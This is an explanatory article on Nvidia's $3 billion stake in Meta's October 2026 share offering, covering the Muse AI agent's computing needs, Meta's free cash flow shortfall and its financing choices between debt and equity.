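# Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta and the expanded Muse partnership (October 2026)

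## What did Nvidia and Meta announce in October 2026?

On 26 October 2026, the American chip designer Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion in Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, through a share sale Meta had launched that morning. In the same press release, the two companies said they would work more closely on Muse, the consumer AI agent Meta launched in the third quarter of 2026, and on the AI models behind it. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

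Nvidia's share purchase is small by either company's standards, but it drew much comment because Meta already buys many of Nvidia's chips and plans to buy more. TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) placed it among the deals that have raised worries about circular financing, in which chip suppliers back the companies that buy their products.

### The two companies

Nvidia designs processors and networking equipment for AI data centers, a business that now brings in nearly all of its revenue. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, the day before the announcement, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers.

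Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter ending in September, up 26% from a year earlier, though its costs grew much faster. It needs Nvidia's chips for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model, and Meta pays for most of it before anyone uses the model. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer a request. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. Each token takes some computation, so the cost of inference rises as people use the model more.

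Meta was buying chips for both purposes long before Muse existed. Its apps rely on AI to pick the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. When the companies signed an earlier agreement in February 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, credited Meta with "the world's largest personalization and recommendation systems", according to ICT Business' *NVIDIA and Meta Sign Multiyear AI Infrastructure Deal*. He also mentioned Meta's AI research, which needs its own computing power.

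Under that February agreement, Meta was to deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026), which put Meta's purchases at about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Such purchases are part of Meta's capital spending, the money it spends on long-lived assets, mostly data centers and chips. Meta expects this spending to total $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Nvidia's $3 billion would cover about 2% of it.

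### What the companies promised

The release of 26 October (Nvidia, 2026) describes some things the companies "will" do, some they "intend" to do and some they "will consider". These differences are worth noting because lawyers usually check the verbs in such releases, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

Nvidia's clearest commitment is that it "will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering". This appears after the paragraphs on technology, without a price, a number of shares, or the type of security Nvidia would buy. Meta was selling two types at once, ordinary voting shares and preferred stock that later converts into them. Either would give Nvidia a stake in Meta as a whole, with no separate share in Muse, which is one of Meta's products. The $3 billion is about 8% of the $37.5 billion that Meta ended up offering that day, and equals two or three days of Nvidia's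 revenue.

The companies also "will partner to expand their work" on Muse and its models to improve both training and inference, and Meta "will also deploy" two Nvidia networking products, Spectrum-X and BlueField-4. Despite its firm wording, the promise to partner contains little that anyone could check a year later, because it includes no deadline or target for speed or cost.

The release then describes much the same joint work again, in softer terms. Meta and Nvidia "intend to further deepen their collaboration" by tuning Muse's software and hardware to work well together. They aim to improve performance and reduce the total cost of ownership, which is the lifetime cost of a system, including power, cooling and upkeep as well as the purchase price. For the largest hardware item, Meta likewise "intends to expand the deployment" of Nvidia infrastructure, including Vera Rubin, the computing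 platform that follows Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its Vera central processors. The sentence gives no number of chips, value or date. The bullet points at the top of the release omit "intends" and say "Meta to expand" its deployment.

The wording is weakest for the two security tools. The companies said they "will also consider" working together on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for deploying agents safely, and on Sentry, which monitors what agents do, but they did not commit to it.

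| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "will" | Nvidia's $3 billion; joint work on Muse and its models; Meta's use of Spectrum-X and BlueField-4 networking |
| "intend to" / "intends to" | Closer work on performance and cost; more Vera Rubin systems and Vera processors at Meta |
| "will consider" | OpenShell and Sentry |

Some press accounts overstated how firm the hardware commitment is. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026) described Meta as "committing" to expand its use of Vera Rubin and said this "locks in demand". The release supports that reading for the networking equipment at most. Any binding order for processors would have to come from the February agreement or from unpublished contracts.

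Much of the October text also continues from February. Meta (2026) announced then that it had adopted Spectrum-X across its infrastructure and that engineers from both companies would speed up AI models for its main workloads. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, also talked about building clusters of computers on Vera Rubin. The October release gives no figure for the expansion, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the chips, if any, are in addition to the "millions" from February. Only the share purchase is clearly new, but naming Muse as the object of the joint work also looks new, as does the possible use of the security tools with it.

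The release credits Meta's models and agents with "frontier-level benchmark performance and surging consumer downloads". TechSpot pointed out that the release gives no figures for either claim.

The longest quotation in the release is from Huang, who called agents "a new computing paradigm" and predicted that Muse could serve billions of people. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Huang resigned in November and that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Someone else at Nvidia will therefore have to act on the parts of the release that were only intentions.

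### The order of events

Earlier in the week of the announcement, on 19 October, Meta's board approved a new class of non-voting stock, Class C. The necessary shareholders agreed the next day, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file after a major event. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows that holding companies tied to Zuckerberg, which had about 56% of the votes, consented in writing without a shareholder meeting. That document, dated 21 October, lists raising capital among the uses of the new shares. Meta published its quarterly results the same day.

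The share sale followed on Monday 26 October, with an initial size of about $35 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). Meta also planned to sell another $60 billion of stock after the Class C shares begin trading in early 2027, for a total of $95 billion. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported the same day that Nvidia and two other chip companies were interested in taking part. Meta's filing put their combined interest at up to $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026) noted that this interest was nonbinding and that the filing did not break it down by company.

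| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Nvidia and Meta announce their multiyear agreement on chips and networking |
| 21 October | Meta reports third-quarter results and sets out its plan for non-voting Class C shares, effective 19 January 2027 |
| 26 October, morning | Meta launches a share sale of about $35 billion; its filing lists up to $5 billion of nonbinding interest from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom |
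| 26 October, about 10 p.m. in California | Meta announces the price and raises the size to $37.5 billion |
| 26 October, about 11 p.m. in California | Nvidia's release: $3 billion for the share sale, and closer work on Muse |
| 29 October | Expected closing of the sale |

Reports disagree about the date of Nvidia's announcement, mainly because of time zones. The release is dated 26 October. 24/7 Wall St. stamped it 1:52 a.m. Eastern time on 27 October, when it was still 10:52 p.m. on the 26th in California, where both companies are based. Reuters' *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (2026) therefore dates the companies' statements to "Tuesday", the 27th.

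Meta (2026) had announced the price of the shares some 50 minutes before that timestamp, so Nvidia's own figure became public only after the price was fixed. Investors who placed orders during the day could know from the filing that chip makers might buy up to $5 billion between them. dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) gives the final sizes as $25 billion of common stock, up from the $22.5 billion planned that morning, and $12.5 billion of preferred stock.

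### Did Nvidia buy the shares?

Nvidia has probably completed its investment in Meta, but neither company appears to have confirmed this. The statements from late October all describe the investment as a future event. Kanchwala reported in *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* that Nvidia and AMD had confirmed "plans" to invest $3 billion and $1 billion respectively, which is a firmer commitment than the nonbinding interest in Meta's filing.

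Nvidia's latest accounts, published on 17 November, cannot include the Meta purchase because they cover a quarter that ended on 25 October, a day before the announcement. Soon afterwards, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, added up Nvidia's purchases of other companies' shares. If those nine months are the ones in the accounts, the Meta stake would come on top of the $58.1 billion. The first quarterly accounts that could include the purchase are those for the period ending in January 2027.

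One faint sign that the wider sale went through is a second Nasdaq ticker for Meta. By late November, Earnings Feed's *META*, a page of company data, listed METAM alongside META. A separate ticker would be expected if the new preferred stock had started trading, but the page doesn't explain the listing, and a ticker wouldn't show who bought the stock. A better reason to think Nvidia has its shares is that a sale seldom collapses in the few days before closing once banks have underwritten and priced it.

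Meta may not have the cash yet, even if Nvidia has completed its purchase. If Nvidia bought common stock, it did so through an arrangement in which banks sell borrowed shares first and Meta collects the money later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) gives 19 November 2027 as the last settlement date.

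## What is Muse, and why does it need so much computing?

Apart from the share purchase, most of Nvidia's release is about Muse, Meta's name for both an agent and a family of AI models. "Muse" alone refers to the agent, and the Muse models are the trained programs it runs on. Meta also uses these models in other products and sells developers access to them. Press accounts sometimes confuse the agent with the models. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, called the agent "an agentic model powered by Muse Spark", as if the agent were itself a model. The difference affects computing costs because Meta can switch the agent to a larger or cheaper model without changing the app.

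### The models and the agent

Muse Spark, the oldest of the models, dates from April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models. Spark is proprietary, so outsiders can use it only through Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that by July it powered the chat assistant in the Meta AI app and developers could connect their own software to it. Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) covered the essay Zuckerberg published at the time, in which he imagined a personal agent for everyone.

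Meta released an update to Spark on 2 September. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the update would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Six days later, Meta launched the agent, which runs on Spark.

| Date (2026) | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Proprietary language model |
| 7 July | Muse Image and Muse Video | Models that generate pictures and video |
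| August | Muse Glimmer | Open-weight model |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Update for coding and agent tasks |
| 8 September | **Muse** | The agent |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Zuckerberg's "first frontier model" |
| By 9 November | Muse Ember | Low-cost model |

### What the agent does and what it costs

A chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague's email, but an agent can, at least in theory, also send it on its own (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

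According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can do tasks such as booking travel, filling in forms, negotiating a bill and selling a car. Muse keeps working after users close the app, and it can make unprompted suggestions based on what it has stored about them. It is available through its own app, the web and WhatsApp. At launch, Meta offered it only to adults in the United States.

Muse needs access to a person's accounts to be of much use. SiliconANGLE mentions email, calendars, finances, health and fitness, and smart home devices. Users choose which of these to connect and how much access to allow. For example, they could let Muse read their email but not send any. Muse is also supposed to ask before it sends a message or buys something. Such broad access carries risks, which is why the companies are discussing security tools.

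Most of this is free. People who want to do more can buy a plan for $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### How many people use it

Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports that this took a month and a half. The headline of Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) slightly overstates the figure, which counts accounts, because some people set one up and never come back.

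Zuckerberg said on the same call that about a quarter of those people use Muse every day, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026). That makes roughly 2.5 million daily users. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, counted over 3 million people who gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million who used it in any way. These figures are reasonably consistent, but they all come from Meta. Muse is still at an early stage. Its daily audience is less than a thousandth of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's older apps each day, and far from Huang's "billions" of users.

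Revell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* that by 22 September Muse was the top free app on Apple's download chart, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. This is some outside evidence for the "surging consumer downloads" in Nvidia's release, at least for September, but a rank doesn't show how many people downloaded the app or kept it.

### Are the models "frontier-level"?

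The release's other claim, of "frontier-level benchmark performance", looks overstated. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Muse Wonder at 44 and Muse Ember at 36 on that index. The firm's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026) lists Anthropic's leading public model at 65.

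A 21-point gap is hard to reconcile with "frontier-level", but the comparison is a little unfair to Meta. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 in November, two weeks after Nvidia's release, so Muse Wonder may have been closer to the best public models in October. Meta also has a version called Muse Wonder Full, which Artificial Analysis did not score and which could well do better.

Ember may be more important than Muse Wonder for an agent that is mostly free. It scored 8 points lower but cost about a fiftieth as much per task. If Ember is good enough for simple steps such as reading a calendar, Meta could use the expensive model only for difficult ones.

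### How an agent books a trip

Suppose a user asks for a flight and a hotel for a weekend in Chicago for less than $900. In the simplest case, a chatbot answers with one model call, meaning the model runs once to turn a piece of text into a reply. The reply offers some suggestions, and the user does the rest.

An agent has to do the rest itself, but a language model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls. The model writes a short instruction in a fixed format, for example to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on this longer text to choose the next step.

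Meta's chat assistant already works partly in this way. *The Tool Harness Meta Didnt Tell You About*, by Mihaysi, describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked the assistant what tools it had and got a list of 16, including tools to search the web, open a page and find a passage in it. A chat reply that needs a web search can therefore take several calls too, but an agent's task usually takes many more.

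For the Chicago trip, the steps might look like this:

1. The model reads the request, along with stored details such as the user's home airport, and writes a plan. It may start subagents, which are separate runs of a model that work on parts of the task, here perhaps one for flights and one for hotels.
2. It calls a calendar tool to check that the weekend is free, and reads the result.
3. It opens travel sites in a browser, reads each page, sets the dates and filters, and opens the offers that look promising. Most of the calls probably fall here, because every page or click can require a new one.
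4. It adds up the prices and checks them against the budget and the calendar. If the total is too high, or a room has sold out in the meantime, it goes back to searching.
5. It shows the user the best option and waits for approval.
6. It fills in the booking forms and pays. Muse can do this through Link, a payment service from the company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once.
7. It reads the confirmation pages to make sure that the bookings went through with the right names and dates, and then enters them in the calendar.

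This sequence is an illustration, but it follows the general pattern described by Vellum, a company with its own AI products, in which Muse makes a plan, uses subagents, works on web pages, and returns to the user when something needs confirming. Meta's safeguards add more work because a separate agent called Sentinel has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet.

The amount of computing depends on both the number of calls and the length of the text, which grows with each step. If the trip takes 20 calls and each adds 2,500 tokens, mainly from web pages, the full record comes to 50,000 tokens. Each call processes the whole record so far, so the first reads 2,500 tokens, the second 5,000, and the last all 50,000. The 20 calls add up to 525,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the record.

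Operators avoid much of this by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed. However, the stored results take up memory, and each new token still requires some computation over all the text before it. Long tasks can also outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Anthropic, whose Claude models also work as agents, describes one remedy in which the model saves a summary of its work so far, though writing the summary also takes computation.

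### The work that AI chips do not do

Much of the work doesn't involve running a model. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. According to Vellum, this machine has a full web browser and storage, and can run code and scheduled jobs. eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?* says data leaves it only for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical data about how the system is running). The model therefore runs elsewhere, presumably on servers with AI chips, while ordinary central processors (CPUs) load the web pages, run their scripts and manage the files.

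A chat reply needs very little of this, but an agent's use can add up. If 10 million people each gave Muse five tasks a day, and each task kept one processor core busy for five minutes, Muse would use about 174,000 cores on average, and more at busy times. The five minutes are a guess, and a browser spends much of its time waiting for websites to respond. Still, a need on this scale would help explain why the October release mentions Nvidia's Vera CPUs as well as its AI chips.

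### How many tokens could Muse need?

Meta hasn't published how many tokens Muse uses. As a rough estimate, if 10 million users each gave it 5 tasks a day, and each task took 50,000 tokens, Muse would use 2.5 trillion tokens a day.

10,000,000 × 5 × 50,000 = 2,500,000,000,000

That is 2.5 trillion tokens a day, or about 29 million a second. The same number of chat replies, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, would use 50 billion tokens a day, one-fiftieth as many.

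The first assumption takes its number from Zuckerberg's count of accounts, and is too high if only a quarter of those people use Muse daily. Five tasks a day may be too high as well. On the other hand, 50,000 tokens counts each token of the Chicago trip only once. Because the calculation is a simple multiplication, a change in any one input changes the total in proportion:

| Change to the assumptions | Tokens a day |
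|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 trillion |
| 2.5 million users, roughly today's daily users | 625 billion |
| 1 task a day | 500 billion |
| 525,000 tokens a task, counting all rereading | 26 trillion |
| 1 billion users | 250 trillion |

With both 2.5 million users and one task a day, the total falls to 125 billion. The plausible range for today is therefore very wide, and 2.5 trillion is not an estimate of what Muse uses. The last row matters more for Nvidia, since Meta designed Muse for billions of people and is buying hardware years ahead.

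A number of tokens does not translate directly into a number of chips. A small model needs far less computation per token than a large one. A chip also reads text faster than it writes it, because it can process many existing tokens at once but has to produce new ones in order. This reduces the number of chips that agents need, because they read much more than they write. Zuckerberg expects the computing that Muse needs to become ten times more cost-efficient within a year, according to Cailian Press. Meta could then serve ten times as many users for the same money if use per person did not rise.

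### How Meta plans to earn money from Muse

Meta usually pays for free services with advertising, but it limited that option for Muse by promising at launch not to share conversations with its ad systems (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). That leaves subscriptions and a fee that Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps complete a sale, as Osmonbekov reported.

The fee makes sense given how people use Muse. Zuckerberg called shopping its largest use. More than a quarter of users had bought something through it, spending an average of over $200 per purchase. If these figures are accurate and each buyer made only one purchase, sales totaled at least $500 million. If Meta had charged 3%, which is purely an assumption, it would have earned $15 million on $500 million of sales, compared with quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion.

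Zuckerberg nevertheless expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Meta's revenue is about $18 per daily user each quarter. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays more than that in the first month. To match it, a free user would have to buy about $590 of goods a quarter through Muse, again assuming a 3% fee. This seems possible for an agent that books flights and hotels, but much less likely for one that mainly sorts email.

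Meta also earns money from the Muse models separately from the agent, by selling developers access to them and offering paid plans for Muse Code, its coding agent. It hopes to provide Muse agents to businesses later, starting with small and medium-sized ones. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the business market would take years to develop.

Whether the consumer agent makes a profit depends heavily on the cost of inference. In the example above, each user needs 7.5 million tokens a month. If a million tokens cost Meta 20 cents, each user costs $1.50 a month, and the fee on one $200 purchase would pay for four months. At $2 per million tokens, the monthly cost is $15, and the same fee would pay for less than two weeks. Zuckerberg also assumes that computing efficiency will keep improving quickly in his forecast that Muse will be highly profitable within a few years.

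## Why did a profitable company need to sell shares?

Meta made an operating profit of about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it spent more cash on data centers and equipment than its business brought in. It could have covered the difference from savings. The share sale makes more sense as a way to pay for the years after 2026, for which Meta has already committed to spending about ten times the cash it holds.

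### Profit and free cash flow

Profit is a company's revenue minus the costs that belong to the same period. Free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus its capital spending. The two can differ widely because a company pays for a server around the time of purchase but deducts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the server, as yearly charges called depreciation.

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers that should last five years. It pays out $10 billion in the first year, but its profit falls by only $2 billion. If it bought the same amount every year, depreciation would also reach $10 billion by the fifth year, and the gap would close. If it doubles its purchases every year instead, the gap keeps growing:

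| Year | Cash spent on servers | Depreciation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $6 billion | $14 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $14 billion | $26 billion |

Meta is in a similar position. Analysts expected it to spend about $140 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Most of that spending has not yet reduced its profits. Assuming the purchases last ten years on average, they would reduce profit by $14 billion a year until the mid-2030s. The effect has already begun. In January, Meta (2026) listed higher depreciation among the infrastructure costs behind most of the year's growth in expenses.

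### Meta's third quarter

Meta reported that its revenue grew 26% to $64.6 billion while its costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion. That left operating income (profit before interest and taxes) of $13.0 billion, down 37%.

The fall was due to a $9.9 billion charge Meta took for its settlement with state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have risen to $22.9 billion from $20.5 billion a year earlier. Net income, the profit after tax, rose from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, but only because a one-time tax charge had depressed the 2025 figure.

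Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion in cash, much more than its profit (Riley, 2026, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*). Part of the difference is depreciation, which lowers profit without using cash in the quarter. Another part is probably the settlement, which Meta recorded as a charge at once but will pay to the states over about a decade.

Meta then spent $34.9 billion on capital items, which left free cash flow at minus $2.1 billion. This was the company's first shortfall in more than a decade (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). Free cash flow had already fallen to $784 million in the second quarter, as Meta (2026) reported in July.

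| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $30.0 billion | $31.9 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Over the year, cash from operations grew by about 9% and capital spending by 80%. If Meta had kept capital spending at its 2025 level, it would have had more than $13 billion left over. The shortfall came from Meta's decision to build faster. Its advertising business was doing well, and the settlement reduced profit far more than it reduced cash.

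A second legal bill could cost more. Hours before Meta published its results on 21 October, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion, about ten weeks of its cash from operations, over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. The order can't have prompted the new class of stock, which Meta's board had approved two days earlier.

### How much more Meta plans to spend

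In April, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026, citing component prices and data center costs. It has since raised the bottom of the range in two steps to $135 billion and left the top unchanged.

Meta's operations brought in $97 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the average of the first three, the 2026 total will be about $129 billion, $6 billion to $16 billion less than planned capital spending. The gap may well be smaller because companies advertise heavily before Christmas. Meta forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion.

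Meta could have paid for this without selling shares. At the end of September it held $82.5 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, more than five times the largest gap in that range. The $37.5 billion it offered in October is more than twice that gap.

The later years look harder to pay for. Almazora, citing Reuters, puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion, or more than six years of cash from operations at the current rate. Meta presumably has many years to pay, and its cash from operations should grow. But it has four giant data center sites under construction, each designed for over a gigawatt, and it expects its total capacity to nearly double in 2026 alone.

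Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, has said that the AI businesses should start to add revenue in 2027. Spending will probably rise too. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, reported expectations that the industry's spending on technology infrastructure would grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate from $140 billion, it would reach about $213 billion, over $80 billion more than the company's operations now generate in a year. This is a rough illustration, since Meta's spending may grow faster or slower than the industry's.

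### What Meta had already borrowed

Meta first borrowed the money it needed. It sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and investors placed orders for about $125 billion. In April 2026 it sold another $25 billion and received orders for about $96 billion.

Demand was still strong in April, but most of the new bonds carried a higher risk premium, the extra interest that lenders want above the rate on US government bonds. Meta could afford this, since each extra tenth of a percentage point on $25 billion costs $25 million a year, less than Meta's revenue in an hour. The higher premium matters more as a sign that lenders might ask for still more if Meta kept borrowing.

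At the end of September, Meta had $80.9 billion of long-term debt, slightly less than in June and about as much as its cash and securities. That isn't a lot of debt for a company of its size, but it is unclear how much more Meta could borrow on good terms while its rivals are also borrowing. Bob Lang, the founder of the options-trading service Explosive Options, told MarketWatch that it wasn't clear how much longer lenders would be willing to provide such large sums.

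Meta has also financed a data center while keeping most of the debt off its balance sheet, the list of what a company owns and owes. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop Hyperion, a $27 billion data center campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the campus under leases that initially run for four years. It also guaranteed part of the campus's value in case it leaves early, so it still bears much of the risk.

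On the day Meta launched its share sale, SpaceX disclosed a similar arrangement. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for total payments of about $40 billion. Such arrangements can make a company's debt look smaller, but the company still has to pay the rent from its future cash.

### Debt or equity?

A company that sells common shares never has to return the money, whereas a company that borrows must pay interest and repay the loan on a fixed date, however its business is doing. In exchange, the new shareholders own part of all the company's future profits.

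If Meta borrowed $37.5 billion, the size of the sale, at 5.5% and deducted the interest from profits taxed at 21%, the interest would cost about $1.6 billion a year after tax. If it raised the same amount all as common shares at $625, the October price, it would issue 60 million new shares, and the buyers would own about 2.3% of the company. Meta's profit, excluding the settlement charge, runs at roughly $76 billion a year, so the buyers' portion would be about $1.7 billion a year.

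The two costs are almost the same at today's profit, but they respond differently when profit changes:

| Meta's profit per year | Interest on $37.5 billion, after tax | New shareholders' part of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $38 billion (half) | $1.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $76 billion (roughly today's rate) | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $152 billion (double) | $1.6 billion | $3.5 billion |

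Selling shares therefore costs Meta more than borrowing if Muse succeeds, but less if it fails. This suits a company spending heavily on something with an uncertain payoff. AI chips can also lose much of their value within a few years, and Meta would still owe the full amount on any bonds it had sold to buy them. The preferred stock, which makes up a third of the October sale, falls between common shares and bonds because it pays a fixed dividend until it converts into common shares.

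Meta says its funding will come from operating cash flow, investment-grade debt, partnerships and equity. Rating agencies consider investment-grade debt fairly safe, and many large lenders prefer it or are limited to it. New equity helps Meta keep that rating because it gives lenders a larger cushion if the business does badly. Selling shares now could therefore make it easier to borrow later.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold $84.75 billion of equity in June 2026, and Meta reportedly studied that sale before launching its own. Alphabet raised more than twice what Meta offered in October, although Meta's full plan of $95 billion is larger. The June sale showed that a very profitable technology company could find buyers for so much new stock, but it may also have used up some of the money available. Ryan Lee of Direxion, a fund company, told MarketWatch that few investors can provide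 sums of this size and that Meta now has to compete with other AI developers for funding as well as chips.

### The case for the sale

Meta says its AI investments "are already generating tangible returns" because people use its apps more and its advertising works better. Its third-quarter results give this some support. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price per ad still rose by 14%. More ads would normally lower the price, so advertisers were willing to pay more. Better AI or a strong advertising market could explain this, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

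The returns so far come mainly from recommending posts and choosing ads. The share sale is meant to pay for "AI infrastructure and personal superintelligence". By "personal superintelligence", Meta means the kind of help it wants Muse to give everyone. Success in advertising is encouraging but limited evidence that a personal agent will make money.

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta could use the same computers for Muse, for selling AI services to other businesses, or for improving its existing apps and ads. He also said that Meta had "not yet found the limit" of what more computing could do for its core business. Having several uses for the computers makes a complete loss less likely. However, the benefit to the core business could shrink as Meta adds more computers, and many other companies are also building data centers to sell AI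 services.

Meta has an immediate use for more computing capacity, because Muse needs so much that Meta hasn't launched it worldwide. But new users won't necessarily bring a profit. Zuckerberg expects Muse to become profitable only once its sources of revenue reach a large scale, even with the efficiency gains he predicts.

Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, supports the plan mainly because the offerings "significantly expand Meta's funding flexibility" beyond its operating cash flow and debt. He also believes Meta will end up with a profitable AI business, "although the path may not be linear". That flexibility is most valuable if borrowing becomes harder, and by then it might be too late to sell shares at a good price.

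### The case against

The most certain cost is dilution, because each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company. If Meta sold the whole $95 billion at $625 a share, it would issue 152 million shares, and the new shareholders would own about 5.6% of the company. Meta would then need about $4.5 billion more in annual profit to earn as much per share as it would have without the sale.

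That is a return of less than 5% on $95 billion. Investors could get nearly as much from safe bonds, so they would want considerably more from a risky project. Otto noted before the results that investors were still asking how Meta's spending would turn into returns for shareholders.

Some shareholders might prefer Meta to build more slowly. It has already made savings elsewhere. It has 15% fewer employees than a year earlier and plans to move money from its loss-making virtual reality business to AI. Building more slowly would reduce its need to sell new shares, but Muse would take longer to reach other countries, and Meta could fall further behind its rivals.

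Meta's shares fell 1.9% on the day it launched the sale, cutting the company's value by roughly $30 billion, nearly as much as it was trying to raise. A single day's movement is weak evidence of what investors thought of the sale, because share prices change for many reasons. The shares had also risen in after-hours trading on 21 October, when Meta first revealed the new class of stock and said it could help raise capital. Investors may have disliked the size or speed of the sale more than the idea itself.

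They also have reason to expect more share sales. Meta has already planned to sell up to $60 billion of shares in 2027, and William Blair's analysts expect investors to keep asking about "the potential for future capital raises". If capital spending reached $213 billion in 2027 and cash from operations stayed the same, the entire $95 billion would cover the gap between the two for little more than a year.

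## How did the share sale work, and what did Nvidia get?

Nvidia probably bought 4.8 million of Meta's ordinary voting shares at $625 each, the same price other investors paid. That is about 0.2% of the company and less than 0.1% of the votes, and Nvidia doesn't seem to have received a board seat or any other special right. Meta may not receive Nvidia's $3 billion until November 2027 because of how it structured the sale.

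### The three parts of the plan

Meta held two share sales in October 2026 and may start a third in early 2027. In the larger October sale, it offered 40 million Class A shares, its publicly traded voting shares, at $625 each, for a total of $25 billion.

Meta also offered 250 million depositary shares at $50 each, for another $12.5 billion. Each depositary share represents one-twentieth of a preferred share with a face value of $1,000, and the smaller unit is easier to trade. Meta said at the launch that it expected to give the banks 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million more depositary shares, in case they sold more than planned. This would add about $1.9 billion if the banks bought them all.

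The third part is a possible at-the-market program of up to $60 billion, in which banks would gradually sell new Class C shares on the stock exchange at the market price. A company can usually pause such a program when its share price is low, so it doesn't know in advance how much it will raise. EconoTimes reported that Meta had not signed an agreement for the program or settled its terms or timing. *Meta's Unusual Stock Split Comes With a $60 Billion Twist* (Duprey, 2026) described the $60 billion as planned capacity.

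| Part | Size | When Meta gets the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 40 million at $625 = $25 billion | By 19 November 2027 |
| Depositary shares | 250 million at $50 = $12.5 billion | At closing, expected on 29 October 2026 |
| Class C shares | Up to $60 billion, price and number open | As banks sell them, from early 2027 at the earliest |

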